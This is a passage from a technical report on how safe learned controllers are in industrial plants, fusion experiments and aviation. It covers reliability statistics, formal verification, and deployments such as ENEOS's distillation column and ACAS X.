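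The learned controller ran stably in both settings. In simulation it cut costs by 18% and the total penalty by 27%. On the real plant it cost 4% more than the rules, and its penalty was three times as large, mainly because the heat it supplied was too often below the target temperature. Wear was better on the plant than in simulation, as the heat and power units ran for 10.8 hours at a time instead of 4.4, though these runs were still slightly shorter than under the rules.

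The trial lasted only three days, and the two controllers started from different storage temperatures, so the exact size of the gap is uncertain. The direction of the gap is clearer because the researchers kept the heat demand and the factory's operating mode the same for both.

Lademann and colleagues attribute the gap to the simulation but don't trace it to a particular error. Several things could have caused it. Manufacturers often don't disclose the control logic inside their components, sensors can be inaccurate, and the fitted model had already shown signs of a mismatch. The controller's strategy may also have made it more sensitive to errors in the simulation. It kept the storage tank permanently active, switched often between charging and discharging, and never used the second heat and power unit. Its results therefore depended heavily on the storage tank, whose heat content the thermometers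 can't fully measure.

The controller used the same strategy in simulation, so a perfect simulator would not have fixed everything. The researchers attribute that strategy to missing forecasts, the reward weights and too little emphasis on future rewards. *Supplementary Material Real-World Benchmarking of Control Strategies in an Industrial Energy System* contains their simulated and real runs, with monitoring data every 60 seconds, so others can look for where the two diverge.

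### Wear, faulty sensors and new equipment

Even an accurate model becomes less accurate as the plant ages. At Darmstadt, boilers and generators gradually lose efficiency, sensors can fail, and a new component can change the whole network. Engineers can look for such changes by comparing measurements with the model's predictions.

Suppose wear cuts the tank's inlet flow by a tenth, so that full flow raises the level by 0.018 m a second instead of 0.02 m. A meter on the outlet measures demand, so the equation can predict how far the level should rise. If each level reading may be wrong by 0.02 m, sensor error can explain a difference of up to 0.04 m between the predicted and measured rise. At full flow, the shortfall of 0.002 m a second adds up to more than that after 20 seconds. Without the outlet meter, the loss would usually go unnoticed, because demand normally varies by more than the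 loss.

Slow sensor drift is harder to detect this way, because each prediction starts from the previous reading and so drifts along with the sensor. Engineers need an independent reference, such as a float at a known height.

Once a comparison shows that the model no longer fits, the proof no longer applies. Switching to the backup controller then makes sense only if the backup can tolerate the same model error, because engineers usually calculate the backup's recoverable region from the same model.

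*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) describes a similar comparison for automated vehicles, between the predicted paths of other road users and the paths they took. Interventions complicate the comparison, because if a monitor brakes and no collision follows, nobody knows whether braking was necessary. Analysts have to simulate what would have happened without the braking, so their evidence again depends on a model.

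### Counting hours without a failure

Engineers can also count failures in the real plant, which requires no equations for the plant. If a controller fails at a constant rate of r per hour, the probability that it runs for n hours without failing is e^(−rn). This probability falls to 5% when rn is about 3. After n hours without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the rate is therefore

r ≤ 3/n.

*Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) applies this calculation to the failure rates in IEC 61508. For 99% confidence, the factor of 3 rises to 4.6.

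| Claimed failure rate | Hours without failure, 95% confidence | Hours without failure, 99% confidence | Time for one plant, 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 10⁻⁴ per hour | 30,000 | 46,000 | 3.4 years |
| Below 10⁻⁵ per hour | 300,000 | 460,000 | 34 years |
| Below 10⁻⁶ per hour | 3 million | 4.6 million | 340 years |
| Below 10⁻⁷ per hour | 30 million | 46 million | 3,400 years |
| Below 10⁻⁸ per hour | 300 million | 460 million | 34,000 years |

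SIL 3 requires a failure rate below 10⁻⁷ per hour in continuous operation. A thousand identical plants could collect the 30 million hours in 3.4 years, but they would be running an unproven controller throughout. A single failure would raise the requirement to about 47 million hours.

The 95% means that if the true rate were above the bound, a clean record of this length would occur less than 5% of the time. It does not mean that the controller has a 95% chance of being safe enough.

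A controller backed by an independent SIL 3 shutdown system needs much less testing, because its failure rate only has to be below about 10⁻⁴ per hour. Four months of operation at ten plants is enough to show this. For equipment that acts on demand, the same formula applies with demands in place of hours. The tank's float switch is allowed to fail on 0.5% of demands, so about 600 tests without a failure are enough.

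### When a clean record misleads

The formula requires a constant failure rate, independent failures, perfect detection of failures, and future conditions that match past ones. The software also has to stay the same. If the water company retrains its controller every month, hours from the old version don't count directly towards the new one.

Ladkin and Littlewood insist that future inputs must have the same distribution as past inputs, not just a similar one. In their example, a particular combination of inputs switches the software into a maintenance mode. That combination never occurred in the operating record. If it occurs occasionally in a new plant, the software will occasionally fail there, however long its clean record. In another case, developers assured assessors that their software did not depend on satellite navigation signals. When the assessors switched on a jammer, the software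 soon stopped working properly.

The calculation can be far too optimistic if failures cluster. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) uses a model in which x is the probability of failure on a demand and λ is the probability that a failure is followed by another. If failures are independent, the chance of passing n tests is (1 − x)ⁿ. If λ is 1, a system that fails once fails every time after that, and the chance of passing all n tests is 1 − x, however large n is. A system with a 1% failure probability would then have a 99% chance of passing a million tests.

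A real plant is unlikely to be that extreme, but a controller that mishandles ice could run all summer without a failure. Thousands of hours of summer operation would then be weak evidence of how it will handle the first frost. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) finds that assessors who start with too little confidence can even lose confidence as successful tests accumulate. This can happen because a very long run without failures can be more likely from a bad system whose failures cluster than from a good one whose rare failures are independent.

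Records also need to show what kind of failure occurred. At the tank, closing the valve needlessly and failing to close it are both errors, but only the second causes a flood. Salako and Muhammad give an example in which a vehicle's safety monitor makes 50,000 decisions, with two false alarms and two missed dangers. They show that if the log lists only "four failures", even cautious use of it can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions.

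### Butler and Finelli's argument

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) gives the classic argument against proving extreme reliability by testing. It considers a system with a 10⁻⁹ probability of failing during a 10-hour mission, which means a mean time to failure of about 10 billion hours. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, testers would expect to wait 114 years for the first failure.

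Butler and Finelli then examine ways to shorten the test. One is to fix each fault as it appears and extrapolate the improvement. In an earlier experiment, a program's failure probability fell from 98% to 0.08% per input as programmers removed faults. Butler and Finelli extend that trend and calculate that the program would reach the target after 23 repairs, but that finding the 23rd fault alone would take about 340,000 years.

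Another approach is to have separate teams write several versions of a program and take a majority vote of their outputs. If three versions each fail once in a million runs, independently of one another, two of them fail together only about three times in a trillion. But it is difficult to show that the failures are independent. In an experiment with 27 versions and a million inputs, Knight and Leveson found far more shared failures than would be expected if the versions failed independently. Extremely rare shared failures are as hard to measure as the failures of a single extremely reliable program.

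Butler and Finelli allow one exception, for slow systems that testers can run much faster than in normal use. If a system receives one input an hour and each test takes 0.1 seconds, the expected test time falls to 32 years, and with one input a day it falls to 16 months. They exclude such systems from their main argument because real-time software usually runs much faster. Some industrial controllers are closer to the exception, though. The Darmstadt controller makes a decision every three minutes. But each decision depends on temperatures that earlier decisions helped to produce, so testers can't use isolated inputs.

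The argument also doesn't rule out moderate reliability. Ashmore's *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (2014) shows that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. He warns that companies may miss chances to reduce risk if they only follow a standard that doesn't require such figures.

### Simulation and SMC-ES

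Simulation can supply the missing test hours. A tank simulator running a thousand times faster than real time on each of a thousand processors covers 30 million hours in 30 hours. But if the simulator assumes the valve acts instantly, the level will not pass 2.6 m in any of those hours. More simulation reduces uncertainty about how the model behaves, but it doesn't correct errors in the model.

Statistical model checking applies this kind of sampling to a formal specification. It runs a model many times, checks each run against the specification, and estimates the possible error (*A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies*, 2023). It can treat a neural network as a black box, but it needs a model that a computer can run.

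*SMC-ES* (Curcio, Mancini and Tronci, 2026) uses this method while designing the controller. The program searches for a neural network that works in a small set of simulated scenarios, then tests it on new random scenarios. If the network fails in any of them, the program adds those scenarios to the original set and resumes the search. Once the network passes enough tests in a row, the program certifies with at least 99% confidence that it violates its requirements in at most 1% of scenarios.

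If a single fixed controller succeeds in 459 random scenarios in a row, we can be 99% confident that its success rate is at least 99%, because 0.99⁴⁵⁹ is just under 0.01. Curcio and colleagues required well over 1,000 successes in a row. Their controllers passed on simulated walking robots and other machines, including versions with random errors in the sensors and motors. When they applied the safety part of the test to 25 ready-made controllers from a public collection, 19 failed.

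The certificate for the hardest robot took almost 17 hours to compute on up to 1,000 processors, equivalent to about 10,900 hours on one. Ordinary learning methods took 5 to 20 hours with one graphics processor.

A 1% limit is also much too loose for most plants. If one scenario is a day at the tank, the certificate allows an overflow every 100 days on average. Showing that the rate is below 10⁻⁷ per hour with 99% confidence would take about 1.9 million simulated days without an overflow. That may be feasible for a simple tank, but probably not for a detailed plant simulator. Curcio and colleagues leave transfer to real hardware for future work, so the certificates so far apply only to the simulated machines.

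### Prior evidence and gradual deployment

Engineers usually start with some information, such as a proof, a code review or experience with similar controllers. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) combines such evidence with operating records through conservative Bayesian inference. Ordinary Bayesian inference requires a probability for every possible failure rate, which assessors can seldom justify. The conservative version needs only a few beliefs and uses the least favourable probabilities that fit them.

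Suppose assessors are confident to degree θ that the rate is at most a, and they want to claim that it is at most b, where b is larger. After n hours without a failure, their confidence in the claim is at least approximately

θe^(−an) / [θe^(−an) + (1 − θ)e^(−bn)].

An assessor who starts with 90% confidence in a failure rate of 10⁻⁸ per hour needs 8.3 million hours of testing to be 95% confident in 10⁻⁷. That is about 950 plant-years, compared with 3,400 without the prior evidence. With 50% initial confidence, the assessor needs about 33 million hours, so the prior evidence does not reduce the testing needed.

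The initial 90% therefore needs its own justification. Zhao and colleagues suggest asking what share of similar systems, verified in a similar way, turned out to be free of safety faults after long service. AI-designed controllers have little such history. A proof can raise initial confidence, but the slow valve shows why even a correct proof can't raise it to 100%.

Some of these claims will be wrong, but companies can limit the damage by expanding slowly. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections* (2025) calls this "confidence bootstrapping", in which safe operation on a small scale justifies moving to a larger one. For each stage, assessors need the probability that the software will run without failure for the next period. Salako (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, derives worst-case values for this probability.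 The water company could start with one tank and a working float switch, then add more tanks as its record of safe operation grows.

### Whether physical models can support guarantees

Researchers disagree about whether formal verification can justify a strong guarantee about the physical world. The essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* argues that it can't, because proofs apply to symbols and every model of a real system is an approximation. In its example, engineers proved that the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021 had no internal faults of certain kinds, but they did not prove that the rover would land. The essay cites an analysis that attributes about 20% of the risk of failure in Mars missions to software, which leaves about 80% of the risk even if the software is perfect.

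A speaker in *Formal Verification is Overrated* adds that a proof based on a world model only shifts the problem to showing that the model matches reality. The speaker would rather spend the effort working out directly what could go wrong. Young argues in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* that attempts to specify correct behaviour face fundamental as well as practical limits.

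On the other side, Dalrymple and colleagues claim only guarantees relative to a world model. A reply published with the essay objects that the essay attacks broader claims than some proponents make. These proponents want, for example, a DNA synthesiser that provably can't make certain pathogens, which is much easier to specify than a machine that never contributes to any harm. Other defenders point out that people already trust bridges, and that the physical laws governing everyday objects are well understood.

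The critics are right that a proof can't show that its own assumptions hold. A water company can know the laws of physics without knowing that its valve has become stiff. But the critics' strongest examples involve human bodies, minds or open surroundings, and a tank can behave unexpectedly in far fewer ways.

For such plants, engineers can prove a result for a range of models instead of one. The tank's controller keeps the level at or below 2.8 m for any valve delay up to 8 seconds and any sensor error up to 0.02 m, as long as the inlet raises the level by no more than 0.02 m a second. In the worst case, the real level is just under 2.64 m when the controller first signals the valve to close, and 8 more seconds of full flow raise it by 0.16 m.

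The company then has three physical assumptions to test, and each is much simpler than "the tank is safe". If 300 representative valve closings all take less than 8 seconds, the company can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of closings will take longer. Doing all 300 in one afternoon would show only the valve's condition that day, so the company still needs a monthly timing test.

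## Evidence from energy and manufacturing

Several companies let learned controllers operate valves and other equipment in working plants without a person approving each command. Others use AI only to advise operators. Most published results come from the companies that sell the AI or operate the plants, and these results cover energy use and product quality in much more detail than safety.

### The distillation column at Yokkaichi

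ENEOS Materials distils butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber, at its plant in Yokkaichi, Japan. One distillation column there runs on waste heat from other parts of the plant, and steam makes up any shortfall. Two valves determine how much waste heat the column recovers and also affect its liquid level, which must stay steady to keep the product pure. A sudden shower can cool the equipment and upset the balance. Operators used to adjust the valves by hand about every 15 minutes, according to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*. Yokogawa, the Japanese automation company that supplied the AI, sponsored the article.

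Yokogawa and the Nara Institute of Science and Technology developed a reinforcement learning algorithm called Factorial Kernel Dynamic Policy Programming (FKDPP) in 2018. Engineers first tried it on a training rig of three connected water tanks and then on a simulated chemical plant (Yokogawa, 2022).

*From Automation to Autonomy*, a Yokogawa presentation (Chai, 2026), lists failed attempts to automate the Yokkaichi column with both model predictive control (MPC) and fixed rules. The AI's savings are therefore less likely to be ones that MPC could easily have achieved. But Yokogawa doesn't explain why those attempts failed, and a better MPC design might have worked. Yoshiro Sakura, a production technology manager at ENEOS Materials, says the company chose a task that still needed frequent human action and left well-functioning PID loops alone.

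The controller trained on a simulator of the column for only 30 to 40 learning cycles. Engineers then compared its commands with past operating data and live readings, and asked experienced operators whether they agreed with its choices. For the next six months, operators read the AI's recommendations and typed in the ones they accepted.

Starting on 17 January 2022, the AI set the valves itself for 35 days. Fixed rules limited its commands. The plant's alarms and emergency shutdown equipment stayed active, as did its interlocks, which block an action unless set conditions hold. Operators could switch the AI off and return to ordinary control.

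Sakura says that nobody took over manually during the 35 days and that all the product met its specification. Operators may have wanted to intervene, however. In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, a member of the plant's staff recalls several phone calls from operators asking whether they could stop the AI, because it was moving the valves in ways they had never considered and this made them nervous.

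After a maintenance shutdown, the trial continued for about a year, while outside temperatures varied by some 40 °C. ENEOS Materials then formally adopted the controller. Yokogawa (2023) reports that it maintained the liquid level with 40% less steam than manual control. This figure doesn't apply to the whole plant. The AI keeps the level within 5% of its target, and the staff would like to reach 2%. In 2026, Sakura said that the system had run for more than four years without problems related to the model.

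Yokogawa's accounts differ on whether the software stayed the same. The 2023 announcement describes one control model that remained in use after engineers modified the plant during a shutdown. The staff interview describes a new, more stable version that started in April 2022, after the shutdown that followed the 35-day (840-hour) run. The accounts agree only if they refer to different shutdowns. If the version changed in April 2022, the 35-day run is evidence about a controller that ENEOS no longer uses.

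Even if the April 2022 version ran continuously for four years without a dangerous failure, that would only show a dangerous failure rate below 9 × 10⁻⁵ per hour with 95% confidence (3 divided by about 35,000 hours), or less than one failure every 16 months on average. That rate would be just low enough for a controller backed by an independent SIL 3 shutdown system. The actual evidence is weaker, because "no model-related problems" is not a count of dangerous failures and the column must have stopped for maintenance during those years.

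### The Fadhili gas plant

Yokogawa has since installed the same algorithm at the Fadhili gas plant of Aramco, the Saudi national oil company. There it controls acid gas removal, in which an amine solution washes hydrogen sulphide and carbon dioxide out of natural gas. Steam then drives the two gases out so the plant can reuse the solution.

According to Yokogawa (2025), several cooperating AI agents, which are learned controllers and not language models, control this process directly. Engineers trained the agents on a simulator, checked their reliability, and connected them to the plant's existing control system so that its safety functions would still apply. They introduced the agents section by section in three phases, until the agents controlled the core of the process.

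In the first results, amine and steam use fell by 10–15% and electricity use fell by about 5%. Yokogawa also reports a steadier process and far fewer manual interventions. It doesn't give the baseline for these results, the measurement period, the operating hours or the number of overrides. A plant could also save amine and steam by washing the gas less thoroughly, so the savings are hard to interpret without the purity of the treated gas, which Yokogawa doesn't report.

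A detailed evaluation was still under way when Yokogawa announced the project in October 2025. Control Global's *AI algorithm helps optimize AGR, and save amine, steam and power* later repeated the initial figures and described the evaluation as unfinished.

Engineer Live's *AI agency* adds that the plant's safety and interlock functions remained intact. The article is less reliable on the algorithm. It says FKDPP needs no predefined model, although the agents learned on a simulator, which is a model of the plant. It also says the agents can adapt to situations missing from their training, but Yokogawa claims this only "to a certain extent".

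An independent panel of engineers has assessed FKDPP, but only for the 2025 Vaaler Award, an industry prize for innovation (Yokogawa, 2025). The award doesn't show how often a controller at Yokkaichi or Fadhili makes a dangerous error.

Such controllers may soon become easier to install. In November 2026 Yokogawa began selling a version of its CENTUM plant control system that supports AI control and includes AI functions as standard, according to Yokogawa's *「AI制御」に対応し「AI推定」機能を搭載した「CENTUM R7.02」を開発・発売* (2026).

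### A cement kiln with two kinds of control

It can be hard to tell how much of a saving comes from AI when the software also uses other control methods. At a Nippon Steel cement plant in Muroran, Japan, software from the engineering company ABB combines MPC with AI to control the kiln, the calciner that preheats the raw material, and the cooler. CemNet's *Nippon Steel plant boosts efficiency with ABB automation* reports that the plant uses 2.2% less heat per tonne and that operators intervene about 80% less often. In the initial phase, the system ran automatically more than 90% of the time.

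CemNet doesn't separate the AI's contribution from that of MPC, or describe what happened when the system wasn't in automatic operation. If operators switched to manual control mainly when conditions became difficult, those periods would reveal more about the system's limits than the 90% of the time it ran automatically.

### Evonik's operator dashboard

Evonik, a German chemical company, also uses AI to save steam in distillation, but its operators decide whether to follow the AI's advice. Its Oxeno business has introduced AI models at plants in Marl, Germany, and Antwerp, Belgium. One application is the separation of 1-butene from similar hydrocarbons. Conventional simulations are too slow for operators to run whenever the raw material changes, so Evonik ran more than a million in advance and used them to build models that combine AI with the known physics and chemistry of the process.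 These models can recommend operating conditions within seconds.

The trade magazine *Chemical Processing* reports that average daily steam use in the 1-butene process fell by 6% after Evonik introduced the dashboard in late 2024, while the product stayed within its specified limits. The figure comes from a paper by Evonik's researchers in *Chemical Engineering & Technology*. It compares steam use before and after the introduction, so other changes may have contributed, such as different raw material or operators paying closer attention to steam. Evonik is developing a way to send the AI's results to the control system automatically, but in its published method, operators still review each recommendation first.

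The 40% saving at Yokkaichi and the 6% saving at Evonik don't show that direct control saves more than advice, because the two columns separate different mixtures and the Yokkaichi figure covers only the steam used to maintain the level. A fair test would use the same AI on the same column, both as an adviser and in direct control. Yokkaichi's operators typed in the AI's recommendations for six months, which could have provided this comparison, but neither company has published the steam use for that period.

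Evonik is testing a different system in Singapore with the software company Imubit. Evonik and Imubit (2026) describe a pilot in which AI gives staff information about a catalyst's remaining life and lets them compare options, such as higher throughput against lower energy cost. The companies are establishing a performance baseline, which should make any later claim of savings easier to check. Evonik will decide on further use only after reviewing the results under its safety procedures.

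An AI can also advise by producing a complete plan. At a craft brewery in Kyoto Prefecture, FKDPP used a simulation of fermentation to produce a temperature schedule. The brewmaster reviewed the schedule and set the temperatures by hand. Fermentation took 240 hours instead of 336, and the beer met all the quality criteria. The AI had no access to the tank, and a person could read the whole schedule before using any of it.

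Full autonomy is still a distant goal in offshore oil and gas. Aker BP, a Norwegian oil company, plans to start production in 2027 at Yggdrasil, a group of North Sea platforms that it will run from a control room on shore. It ultimately aims to start the platforms with a single button. Gerhard Koch of Siemens Energy, which supplies the control systems, writes in POWER that AI will provide alerts, lists of priorities and shift plans, and that human operators must keep final authority. One reason he gives for caution is that a single wrong step in a shutdown or restart can lose a week of production.

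### Data-centre cooling

Google went from AI advice to direct AI control of cooling in its data centres within about two years. In 2016 its AI laboratory, DeepMind, reported that recommendations from neural networks had cut cooling energy by up to 40%. Operators had to review and carry out the recommendations, which took considerable effort.

In 2018 DeepMind described a system that controlled a data centre's equipment directly. Every five minutes it read thousands of sensors, predicted how much energy different combinations of settings would use, and chose the most efficient combination that met its safety constraints. The data centre's own control system checked the chosen settings before applying them. Operators could turn off AI control at any time and return the site to its ordinary rules. DeepMind also restricted the AI to a narrower operating range than the equipment allowed, which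 sacrificed some savings for reliability.

The savings, measured against the sites' historical performance, grew from about 12% to about 30% over nine months as the system collected more data. A controller that keeps changing can't build up a long safety record, which makes the separate check by the unchanging local control system more useful.

DeepMind and Google later tested reinforcement learning at two other facilities with Trane, a maker of cooling equipment. In 2022 they reported energy savings of about 9% and 13%. A building that already runs efficiently has less energy to save, so the smaller figures don't necessarily mean that the AI was worse.

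### Fusion experiments

A tokamak uses magnetic fields to hold a hot plasma inside a ring-shaped chamber. Stretching the plasma vertically improves its confinement but also makes it unstable, so a small movement up or down grows exponentially unless a magnetic coil pushes the plasma back. An uncontrolled movement can put severe forces on the machine.

In 2022 DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center demonstrated learned control on TCV, a tokamak in Lausanne. A single neural network, trained in simulation, controlled all 19 of the magnetic coils that shape and position the plasma. Its control targets included the plasma's vertical position.

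*Reinforcement learning for vertical position control on the EXL-50U spherical tokamak* (Xing, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes a controller for only the plasma's vertical position. The Chinese energy company ENN owns EXL-50U and employs most of the researchers. Of 251 recent plasma pulses on the machine, 95 ended in a disruption, a sudden loss of the plasma. Loss of vertical control caused 77% of these disruptions.

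The neural network reads the height of the plasma and sets the voltage of one coil. During training, it received a reward whenever the plasma moved closer to the middle of the chamber. The researchers trained it on a simulation reconstructed from one pulse, then tested it on a simulation of another against the machine's usual PID control and LQR, a standard linear method. They also tested versions of the network and LQR with an added integral term like the one in PID. Each controller had to move the plasma up by 5 cm and back down.

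| Controller in simulation | Time to settle within 5 mm | Accumulated error, weighted by time (lower is better) | Typical coil voltage |
|---|---|---|---|
| PID | 77 ms | 6.67 | 35.7 V |
| LQR | Never settled | 96.07 | 37.7 V |
| LQR with integral term | 79 ms | 9.20 | 36.8 V |
| Neural network | 10 ms | 14.14 | 24.4 V |
| Neural network with integral term | 19 ms | 3.06 | 30.3 V |

By itself, the neural network settled fastest and used the least voltage, but its accumulated error was twice that of PID. Adding an integral term, a very old control technique, reduced the error to less than half of PID's.

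The researchers then let the neural network control the real plasma in more than ten pulses. It acted only during a set window, and the machine's ordinary control system ran the rest of the pulse. For seven pulses, they compared 100 milliseconds of PID control with the next 100 milliseconds under the neural network. The average error was usually between 1 and 5 mm for both controllers. The neural network used less voltage in all seven.

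The comparison covers 0.7 seconds of operation for each controller. PID always ran first, so any change that recurs at the same point in each pulse could have favoured one controller. In one pulse, the neural network stayed in control while the operators' programme reduced the plasma current, a phase that the seven-pulse comparison leaves out. The plasma then drifted off centre and its oscillations grew, because the plant no longer matched the conditions the network had been trained for.

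Xing and colleagues showed that a learned controller can hold a real plasma about as accurately as PID with less effort. They don't report whether it reduces disruptions, which was the main reason for improving vertical control. To find out, they would have to use it throughout many pulses, including the phase in which it performed badly.

### Electricity networks and nuclear plants

Electricity networks could use learned controllers to coordinate millions of electric cars, heat pumps and home batteries. Small changes in when these devices draw power could replace several large power stations, but one central computer can't practically direct them all. Multi-agent reinforcement learning instead trains many controllers to act together, each making its own decisions.

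The University of Oxford's *SAGEflex project to address lack of rigorous AI safeguarding* says a lack of safety guarantees has kept network operators and the companies that coordinate such devices from adopting this method. Safety is hard to guarantee because individually acceptable decisions can be dangerous together. For example, if every car in a street starts charging when electricity becomes cheap, each charger stays within its own limit while the shared cable overloads.

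SAGEflex, a project in ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme, is developing safety specifications, test problems of increasing difficulty, and software for training and comparing controllers. PSAL Oxford's *ARIA SAGEflex* lists two research results from 2026. One is a training method for coordinating many devices within the network's limits. The other uses reinforcement learning to adjust the power of processors in AI data centres so that the centres can help stabilise the grid's frequency. Neither is a controller in service, and ARIA has dropped the phase that would have funded a product.

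Oxford's statement concerns one method for coordinating small devices, so a network operator somewhere could still be using another kind of learned controller in a closed loop, for example to regulate voltage at a single substation. But good performance in a simulated grid competition isn't evidence of such use.

It is also not established that any nuclear power station runs a learned controller in a closed loop. The Diablo Canyon plant in California introduced generative AI in 2024 to search technical documents, but the AI has no control over the reactor. The fusion experiments are poor evidence for fission plants because a tokamak pulse that goes wrong ends almost at once, whereas the fuel in a fission reactor keeps producing heat after shutdown, and the cooling system has to keep working.

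### Energy savings and accident records

A controller can save energy by reducing a safety margin. Suppose the water company lets an AI choose the tank's set point, and the AI raises it from 2.0 m to 2.6 m to store more water while electricity is cheap. The change lowers the company's bill but adds a risk that the bill doesn't show. If the valve then sticks open when there is no demand, the level reaches the 2.8 m limit in 10 seconds instead of 40.

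A saving can also come with better safety. The steadier liquid level at Yokkaichi probably keeps the column further from its limits more of the time. To tell whether safety has improved, engineers need to know how close the plant comes to those limits, which an average reduction in steam use doesn't measure.

The absence of reported accidents is weak evidence too, because the other layers of protection can prevent accidents even when the controller is poor. Suppose a controller gives a dangerous command once a month, and the interlocks and operators stop 999 out of every 1,000 such commands. Over four years it would give 48 dangerous commands, but the plant would still have a 95% chance of no accident.

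Yokogawa counts the reduced workload at Yokkaichi as a safety benefit, because operators who enter fewer commands have fewer chances to make a mistake. This is plausible, but Yokogawa doesn't report how many mistakes operators made before or after the change. Operators who rarely move the valves may also lose the practice they need to take over if someone switches the AI off.

Companies also have more reason to publicise a successful trial than a disappointing one. University researchers published the result from Darmstadt, where a learned controller saved money in simulation but cost more than the old rules on the real plant. A supplier with a similar result might well have kept it private, so the average saving is probably higher in published cases than in all trials.

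The plants' own records may already contain much better evidence. A control system can log each time a fixed rule limits the AI's command, an alarm sounds, an interlock trips or an operator switches the AI off. ENEOS Materials could compare its alarms and interlock trips per thousand hours with those from the years when people moved the valves by hand.

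## Evidence from transport

Safety is better documented publicly in road and air transport than in most factories, because regulators require crash reports and investigators examine the crashes. The four systems below range from one that performs a single narrow task to one that drives anywhere in a city.

| System | Duty | Possible responses | Origin of the decision rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xa | Warn airline pilots of an imminent mid-air collision | 16 advisories on climbing or descending, or silence | A table that a computer optimised |
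| Auto GCAS | Stop a fighter jet from hitting the ground | One recovery manoeuvre | Conventional engineering |
| Paris Line 14 train protection | Keep each train within its speed and distance limits | Braking | A formal specification, refined into code with proofs |
| Waymo robotaxi | Carry passengers on public roads | Any combination of steering, speed and route | Largely machine learning |

### How ACAS X chooses an advisory

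Large airliners have carried the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) since the 1990s. It projects the paths of both aircraft in straight lines and applies a long list of if-then rules to decide whether the pilot should climb or descend. In *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025), Katz, Moss and colleagues, some of whom helped develop the successor to TCAS, cite simulations which estimate that TCAS cuts the risk of collision by a factor of about 8 if one aircraft has it, and about 62 if both have it and their pilots respond. But needless alerts increased as air traffic grew, and engineers found it hard to predict what any change to the rules would do.

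The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) therefore funded a replacement, ACAS X. Its designers described the problem as a Markov decision process, a model in which each action leads to various next states with known probabilities. In the airliner version, ACAS Xa, a state consists of the height difference between the aircraft, their climb rates, the previous advisory, and the time until they are dangerously close horizontally. The model assumes that the other aircraft changes its climb rate at random and that the pilot reacts after a random delay. It assigns a very large penalty to a collision and a small one to issuing, strengthening or reversing an advisory.

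A computer works backwards from the moment of possible collision, where the cost of every state is known. One step earlier, it calculates for each state and each advisory:

cost = cost of the advisory + average over possible next states of the lowest cost from there.

It repeats this for each earlier step and stores the results in a table. Suppose the penalty is 10,000 for a collision and 10 for an advisory to climb. If the risk of collision is 1% without the advisory and 0.1% with it, the expected penalties are 100 and 20, so the system issues the advisory. If the risks are only 0.05% and 0.01%, the expected penalties are 5 and 11, so it issues no advisory.

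Some of the resulting behaviour looks odd. The system can stay silent when a collision is seconds away, because neither climbing nor descending would help. When a distant aircraft is at nearly the same height, the system may also wait until it is clear which aircraft will end up higher.

In flight, the sensors leave some uncertainty about the true state, so the onboard computer looks up the penalties for each advisory in several possible states and averages them by probability. It then adds penalties for circumstances such as flying close to the ground and selects the advisory with the lowest total. The pilot carries out the advisory, so ACAS Xa doesn't control the aircraft in a closed loop.

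The main logic is this optimised table, not a neural network, although MGHPCC's *ACAS X*, a web page from a Massachusetts computing centre, describes the whole family of systems as using machine learning. Neural networks appear only in research on compressing the table, which produced the ACAS Xu networks that verifiers now use as a standard test.

### Testing the table

Developers tested ACAS X mostly in simulation, over billions of virtual flight hours according to MGHPCC. The simulated encounters came from a statistical model based on nine months of radar tracks across much of the United States. Developers counted near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft come within 500 ft (about 150 m) horizontally and 100 ft (30 m) vertically. They also used reinforcement learning to search for the most likely ways the system could fail. Tuning the table took 15 months.

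During two flight-test campaigns, crews flew 279 scripted encounters, which revealed several performance issues that simulation had missed and helped developers correct the simulator. A nine-month evaluation across the United States then led to further changes in the traffic alerts and in the software that tracks other aircraft.

In *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015) checked a development version of the ACAS X table against a mathematical proof. They proved the positions and speeds from which each advisory keeps the aircraft apart. A program then compared these safe regions with the table's advice at all 648.6 billion grid points. With a pilot who reacts after 3 seconds, either the table's advice was provably safe or no other advisory was at 97.7% of the points. At the other 2.3%, about 15 billion points,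 a different advisory would have been provably safe.

In one counterexample, an aircraft is climbing at 3,000 ft per minute towards another that is 1,200 ft higher and descending at the same rate. If both carry on, they pass more than 700 ft apart vertically. The table's advice is "do not climb", which levels the first aircraft off in the other's path, and a near collision follows about 20 seconds later. The cause was a poor estimate of the horizontal timing, which the developers then began to improve.

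The 97.7% gives rare and common situations the same weight, so it is not a probability of safety. It also includes situations in which no advisory could have helped, though these made up only 0.26% of the 4.5 million head-on situations in Jeannin and colleagues' check of an earlier version. Many of the 15 billion counterexamples may be harmless, because the analysis assumed that the pilot follows the first advisory forever, whereas ACAS X can correct its advice a few seconds later.

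The proof also assumed that sensors are perfect and that the other aircraft flies straight at a constant climb rate. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (2021) later allowed for manoeuvres by the other aircraft. Jeannin and colleagues checked only the grid points, but in flight the system interpolates between them. An advisory can be best between grid points even if it is not best at any of the surrounding ones.

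According to FlightGlobal, an EU regulation that took effect on 10 March 2025 lets airlines use either ACAS Xa or the current version of TCAS on aircraft authorised to carry more than 19 passengers. The FAA also has an approval standard for ACAS Xa equipment. The standard for the helicopter version, ACAS Xr, was still a draft in March 2026, when EUROCAE invited comments on it (*Open Consultation for ED-354*, 2026).

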